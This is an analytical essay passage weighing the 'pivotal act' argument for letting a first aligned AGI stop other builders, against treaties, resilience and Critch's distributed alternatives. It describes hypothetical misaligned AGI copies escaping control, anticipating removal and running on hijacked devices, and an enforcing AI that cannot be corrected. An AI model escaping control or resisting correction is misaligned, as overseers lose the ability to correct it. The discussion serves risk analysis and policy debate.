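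Computing power favors the optimists as long as the rogue AI has to steal it. Two million hijacked television boxes have about as much computing power as 40 H100 chips, while a single large AI data center has 100,000 or more of those chips. But defenders are protected only while they keep their much larger share. Suppose a rogue AI starts with 1 percent of the resources and doubles them every month, while everyone else doubles theirs every two months. It would catch up in a little over 13 months. Christiano's assumption rules this out, because the other groups would copy whatever made the rogue AI grow faster. Byrnes thinks they often would not, because the faster strategy might be illegal or require trusting an AI that nobody can check. People could sometimes remove these obstacles by changing the law or giving their AIs more freedom, but giving AIs more freedom would also make an accident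 with a defensive AI more likely.

The hardest disagreement is over whether there are attacks that defenders cannot stop. Copying the attacker's strategy works well when both sides are trying to acquire something, such as money or computers. It does not help against an attack that only destroys, because the victims of a pathogen gain nothing by releasing one of their own. They need a different defense, and its cost may have no relation to the cost of the attack. If a pathogen costs $10 million to make and cleaning the air in the world's buildings costs $1 trillion, the defense is 100,000 times as expensive as the attack, and defenders with 99 times the attacker's resources cannot pay for it in time.

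Buterin can answer that the filters would also stop every later airborne pathogen and keep people healthier in the meantime, so it makes sense to pay for them in advance. That argument is good for germs that spread mainly through indoor air, but poor for mirror bacteria living in soil and water, if those turn out to be as dangerous as biologists fear.

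## Does the difference rescue the case for stopping other builders?

If some attacks have no affordable defense, people have to keep anyone from building an AGI that would use them. In the proliferation argument, this is the first aligned AGI's job.

The argument's defenders can describe a misaligned AGI that copies itself to machines its makers do not control, foresees attempts to remove it, and escapes through a mistake, so nobody has to intend harm. No current system comes close to doing all of this. Even if a future AGI could, that would support some steps of the argument much more than others.

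### Premise by premise

| Step | Effect of the difference |
|---|---|
| 1. The ability to build AGI spreads | Almost none, because the spread depends on chips and published research |
| 2. Some builder will fail to align it | Some, because a careless builder is enough, though training is no more likely to go wrong |
| 3. One failure is enough for global disaster | Large, because copies that plan are much harder to remove |
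| 4. Laws and treaties will not stop every builder | None, and it may even weaken the premise |
| 5. The first aligned AGI must stop the others | None, and it makes the remedy more dangerous |

Premise 3 gains the most, but it still needs a further claim, that the copies can do something deadly enough.

The difference affects premise 4. States want nuclear weapons because they can control how the weapons are used. A misaligned AGI would serve nobody, so a government that believed in the danger would have no reason to build one and good reason to help stop others. But each government may trust its own engineers to get alignment right.

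The conclusion depends on every step, so strong evidence for one step gives only limited support to the whole argument. Suppose someone gives premise 1 a 90 percent chance of being true, premise 2 80 percent, premise 3 100 percent, premise 4 50 percent, and the final step 20 percent, in each case assuming that the other steps hold. The whole argument then has only a 7 percent chance of being sound. Raising the final step to 80 percent would bring it to 29 percent, but self-replication has no bearing on that step.

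### Prevention by treaty

A worse disaster justifies more effort to prevent it, whoever makes the effort. Suppose the risk of disaster is 10 percent, and a treaty would cut it to 4 percent. An enforcing AI would cut it to 2 percent but has a 5 percent chance of causing the disaster itself, so the total risk would be about 7 percent. If the disaster were ten times as bad, both options would prevent ten times as much harm, and the treaty would still be better. With other probabilities the AI would be the better option, but not because of the size of the disaster.

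Yudkowsky and Soares, who think a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, now ask for a treaty. The online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and would set up an international agency to keep anyone from building one. Its main rules are:

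- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations, or retrain an existing one with more than 10^23.
- Developers must report training runs above 10^22 operations in advance.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must sit in a declared facility under the agency's monitoring.
- Governments must ban research that the agency judges too dangerous, including some work on better training methods.

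These limits are much stricter than current law. By the earlier estimate, a model like Qwen3.6-27B, which falls below the European and Californian thresholds, took about six times as much training compute as the treaty would allow.

Without the research ban, extreme as it looks, the limit on chips would soon fail. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a similar proposal from MIRI, cites a trend in which the operations needed for a given level of ability fall to a third every year. After five years at that rate, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about a week. Eventually ordinary home computers would be enough, and Scher and colleagues think monitoring those would be wrong even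 if it were possible.

The treaty is an attempt to achieve by political means the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky considered a remote possibility in *AGI Ruin*. It could still involve violence, because the draft lets states sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware if sanctions and other pressure fail, even in countries that never signed. Critics who compare the proliferation argument to a first strike on the Soviet Union can fairly object to this clause as well. But people would make each of these decisions, and nobody would have to trust an AI.

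Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the will to sign the agreement, and that a secret project or a non-signatory country could defeat it. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), signatories would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders, but they would have to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against them.

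Others who fear superintelligence also want to slow its development. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. None of this proves that a treaty would work. If it would not, premise 4 stands, and the defender can fall back on the enforcing AI.

### The AI that does the stopping

To stop every builder, an AI would have to find projects in many countries, including hidden ones, and overcome people who tried to protect them. It would have to keep doing this as long as new builders appeared. It would therefore need much of the reach and autonomy that make a misaligned AGI frightening, as Yudkowsky accepts in *AGI Ruin*.

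Defenders answer that an aligned system is a different case, because reach and autonomy do harm only when they serve the wrong goals. That is right, so what matters is how likely the makers are to have succeeded. Let a be the chance that the enforcing AI is misaligned and causes the disaster itself. Let r be the chance that the other builders cause it if nobody stops them, and s the share of that risk that enforcement removes. Enforcement reduces the total risk only if

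a + (1 − a)(1 − s)r < r

If r is 10 percent and s is 90 percent, a must be below about 9 percent. If r is 87 percent, the earlier figure for ten builders over ten years, a could be as high as 86 percent. So someone who expects the other builders to fail would accept a very unreliable enforcer.

But a and r tend to rise together. The main reason to expect other builders to fail is that alignment is hard, and it is hard for the first builder too. Anyone who defends stopping the others needs a reason to think that the first builder has solved alignment when the others have not, and that it can tell it has.

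The threatened builders and their governments would try to bribe, arrest or attack the enforcer's operators. If the operators have an off switch, anyone who captures them can make them use it. Without one, they have no way to correct a flaw that appears later. Byrnes thinks only a few options might prevent out-of-control AGI, and one of them is a friendly AGI that does not accept correction. The remedy may therefore require people to trust an AI they cannot correct.

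In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch (2022) accepts that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But Critch denies that the first company to build AGI must therefore use it to stop the others. Critch argues that long before it has AGI, such a company will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders can then help regulate everyone.

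Critch also argues that planning a pivotal act does harm before any AGI exists. Normally, a company that comes second in a race still has a business. If it expects the winner to destroy its hardware, it has much more to gain from skipping a month of safety tests, and its staff may fear for their physical safety. The company that plans the act has to hire people willing to attack others' property, which creates distrust inside the company. Once those people have a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it before rivals can defend themselves.

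Critch thinks humanity should be able to destroy hardware in emergencies, for example with devices that disable electronics using a non-nuclear pulse, but that AGI developers should not be the ones planning to build this capability.

In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggests spreading the work among several states and companies. Some would make the internet more secure, while others would build and install a network of pulse devices to shut down any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. No single institution would then have to transform the world at once.

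Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices and monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his example to be frank about how frightening such acts are. Another commenter doubted that anyone could build a system complex enough to detect rogue AI yet secure enough that a rogue AI could not hack it.

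Yudkowsky asked good questions, and he and Soares later answered several of them in the treaty they published. A 15-member council would approve inspections, a suspected site would have to open within 24 hours, and sanctions would normally come before force. That is much closer to Critch's distributed process than to an AGI that burns GPUs. Such a ban is a pivotal act in the term's older, wider sense, but it does not need an aligned AGI, so it cannot support the proliferation argument's conclusion.

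*Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* makes a broader case against a plan it says MIRI had in about 2013, to build an AI that would change the world for the better. It argues that the plan was bad even if alignment turned out to be easy. A small team could never be confident that it had found every hidden problem, so a careful team would never launch, which made the plan pointless, and launching anyway would be reckless. The paper also argues that most of the world would not have trusted the team with that power.

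A commenter objected that listing a plan's faults is not enough to reject it, because its supporters already considered it very bad and thought every alternative was worse. This objection is fair and also applies to the enforcing AI, whose dangers rule it out only if some alternative is less dangerous.

### Copies that are already loose

Stopping builders does nothing to the systems they have already released. If a replicator is spreading with an R of 1.5 when the last AI company closes, its R is still 1.5 afterward. Scher and colleagues, whose treaty is designed mainly to control training, write that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once one exists, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be far more intrusive.

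A defender can reply that an AI able to find every GPU could also find the escaped copies. Destroying the GPUs would remove many of the copies' hosts, but it would miss models small enough to run on ordinary processors, such as those in television boxes. Removing those models too would mean getting into devices in millions of homes, which would require an AI with even more power than one that only stopped builders.

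The defender's better reply is that stopping builders would keep weak replicators weak. Even if two million hijacked television boxes could share the work perfectly, they would need nearly 20 years to do the 10^25 operations in a training run at Europe's threshold. Replicators could improve much faster by downloading better models as companies published them, but a halt would end that supply.

So stopping later builders can still be useful after weak systems have spread. A halt, which a treaty or law could impose, can prevent a global disaster only if it comes before any replicator is strong enough to cause one. The copying ability that makes premise 3 more plausible is therefore also a reason to act before the first AGI exists, when there is no aligned AGI to enforce a halt.

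### Dangerous knowledge in anyone's hands

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that people who worry about superintelligence pay too much attention to whether it would go rogue. Nielsen thinks the basic danger is the power it gives, no matter who uses it. The physics that made modern electronics possible also made nuclear weapons possible, and a machine that understands nature far better than people do would uncover dangerous facts along with useful ones. The worst discovery would be a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy way to kill nearly everyone.

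Nielsen considers training AIs to refuse dangerous requests an unstable solution. Armies, open-source developers and companies disagree about what an AI should refuse, and users can cheaply remove the refusals from a published model. Building a machine that understands the world is a clear technical goal, but people have to keep negotiating which truths it should withhold.

Few people want to cause an apocalypse, but Nielsen points to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Some of its leaders worked to bring about the end of the world. Police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, yet the cult's attacks killed only dozens. The cult lacked skill, among other things, and an obedient superintelligence could supply that skill.

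If Nielsen is right, the defender's reply addresses a secondary issue, because an AGI that never copied itself and always obeyed could still help someone end the world. The comparison with biology would also apply again, since the most plausible recipes for ruin are pathogens.

Nielsen's view partly supports the proliferation argument. If an aligned AGI is dangerous in the wrong hands, premise 2 no longer depends on anyone failing at alignment, and there is more reason to limit the number of builders. But the first builder is then a danger too. Nielsen recognizes that one organization with an aligned superintelligence might prevent others from building their own, but only by rising to "totalitarian dominance". Nielsen would rather people strengthened governance and defenses outside the AI companies, and considers a pause one useful option, but admits to having no complete plan.

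Nielsen goes too far in treating the agent's role as secondary. If police arrest a person who has a recipe, the recipe does nothing more until someone else uses it. A misaligned AGI could keep its own copies running, try a second recipe when the first failed, and work against efforts to stop it. It might not even need a recipe. If AIs already ran the power grid, the ports and the farms, they could kill a great many people by stopping work together. Alignment matters a great deal in these cases, and preventing misuse would not be enough.

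### Bans or resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, the goal of keeping AI in few hands. In *AI as Normal Technology* they call it infeasible and probably counterproductive, and they warn that it creates single points of failure and concentrates power. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society to withstand misuse and accidents. Their program includes protecting democratic institutions, building defenders' skills, and taking measures that would help however AI develops.

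They returned to the subject in 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on one chokepoint, while resilience spreads defenses across society. A ban with a 95 percent chance of holding in any given year has only about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years. If a government has relied on the ban and neglected hospitals and computer security, it has few other defenses when the ban fails. They think governments underinvest in resilience because it requires competent everyday policymaking, and because rules for a few AI companies are easier to justify than changes across society.

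The best answer is again that some attacks may have no affordable defense. Scher and colleagues add that attackers may do great harm even where defenders would eventually win, if they have capable AI before anyone has repaired the world's software. Resilience has to work against every kind of attack, so the risk grows with the number of kinds that advanced AI makes possible. If it makes ten new kinds possible, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of being impossible to defend against, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one is.

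Resilience can be expensive even against a danger as familiar as fire. Nielsen cites an estimate that Americans spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire. Societies had thousands of years to develop these protections, and people hardly notice most of them because they are built into walls and wiring.

This is a strong answer to anyone who relies on resilience alone. Narayanan and Kapoor can reject it only by denying that AI will soon be able to produce such attacks. They write that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The answer supports a delay, during which people could also build defenses, but it does not support an enforcing AI. That would be the most brittle arrangement, because the whole world would depend on one system with no backup.

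MIRI's researchers now object to that concentration of power. Critics say their treaty would help authoritarian governments by centralizing chips and tracking researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. A successful pivotal act would also start with a few people controlling one.

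### The same test for a pathogen

To see how much the difference matters, suppose that ten laboratories can make a mirror bacterium and ten companies can build AGI. Each laboratory and each company has a 0.2 percent chance per year of a release that nobody stops and that causes a global disaster. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one disaster is 45 percent in both cases.

In this example, where all the numbers are invented, an agreement among the makers lowers the yearly risk by 90 percent for mirror bacteria, because almost nobody has much to gain by making them, but by only 30 percent for AGI. Force lowers it by 90 percent in both cases. For biology, force means that one country's army takes over the laboratories, with a 10 percent chance of starting an equally destructive war. For AGI, it means using an AI that stops other builders and has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned.

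| Response | Mirror bacteria | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 45% |
| Agreement | 6% | 34% |
| Force | 15% | 15% |

Force is a better choice than a treaty for AGI but a worse one for mirror bacteria. The two dangers are equally likely and equally deadly, and differ only in how well a treaty works against them. If a treaty could cut the yearly risk from AGI by three quarters, it would leave a risk of 14 percent and be a better choice than the enforcing AI. The AI would also lose its advantage if it had a 30 percent chance of being misaligned.

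A defender might object that AGI should have a higher yearly risk than a bacterium because it can plan. Suppose planning makes AGI ten times as dangerous, at 2 percent per builder per year. Without any response, disaster within 30 years is then almost certain. An agreement that cut the yearly risk by 90 percent would lower the 30-year chance of disaster to 45 percent, while the enforcing AI would lower it to 51 percent. The greater danger makes both responses more urgent, but it doesn't make force the better choice.

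To support a pivotal act against AGI builders but oppose an army's seizure of biology laboratories, the defender therefore has to add three claims:

- Agreements will restrain AGI builders much less than they restrain biologists.
- An aligned AGI could actually stop the other builders, without starting a war or some other disaster on the way.
- Its makers can be confident enough of its alignment before they give it that task.

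The first claim has the most support, because AGI's makers could gain far more from it than anyone could from mirror bacteria. But this would be true even if AGI could not copy itself or plan. Defending the third claim would require evidence from systems strong enough to carry out the act, and *AGI Ruin* itself warns that some alignment problems may not appear until systems are that strong.
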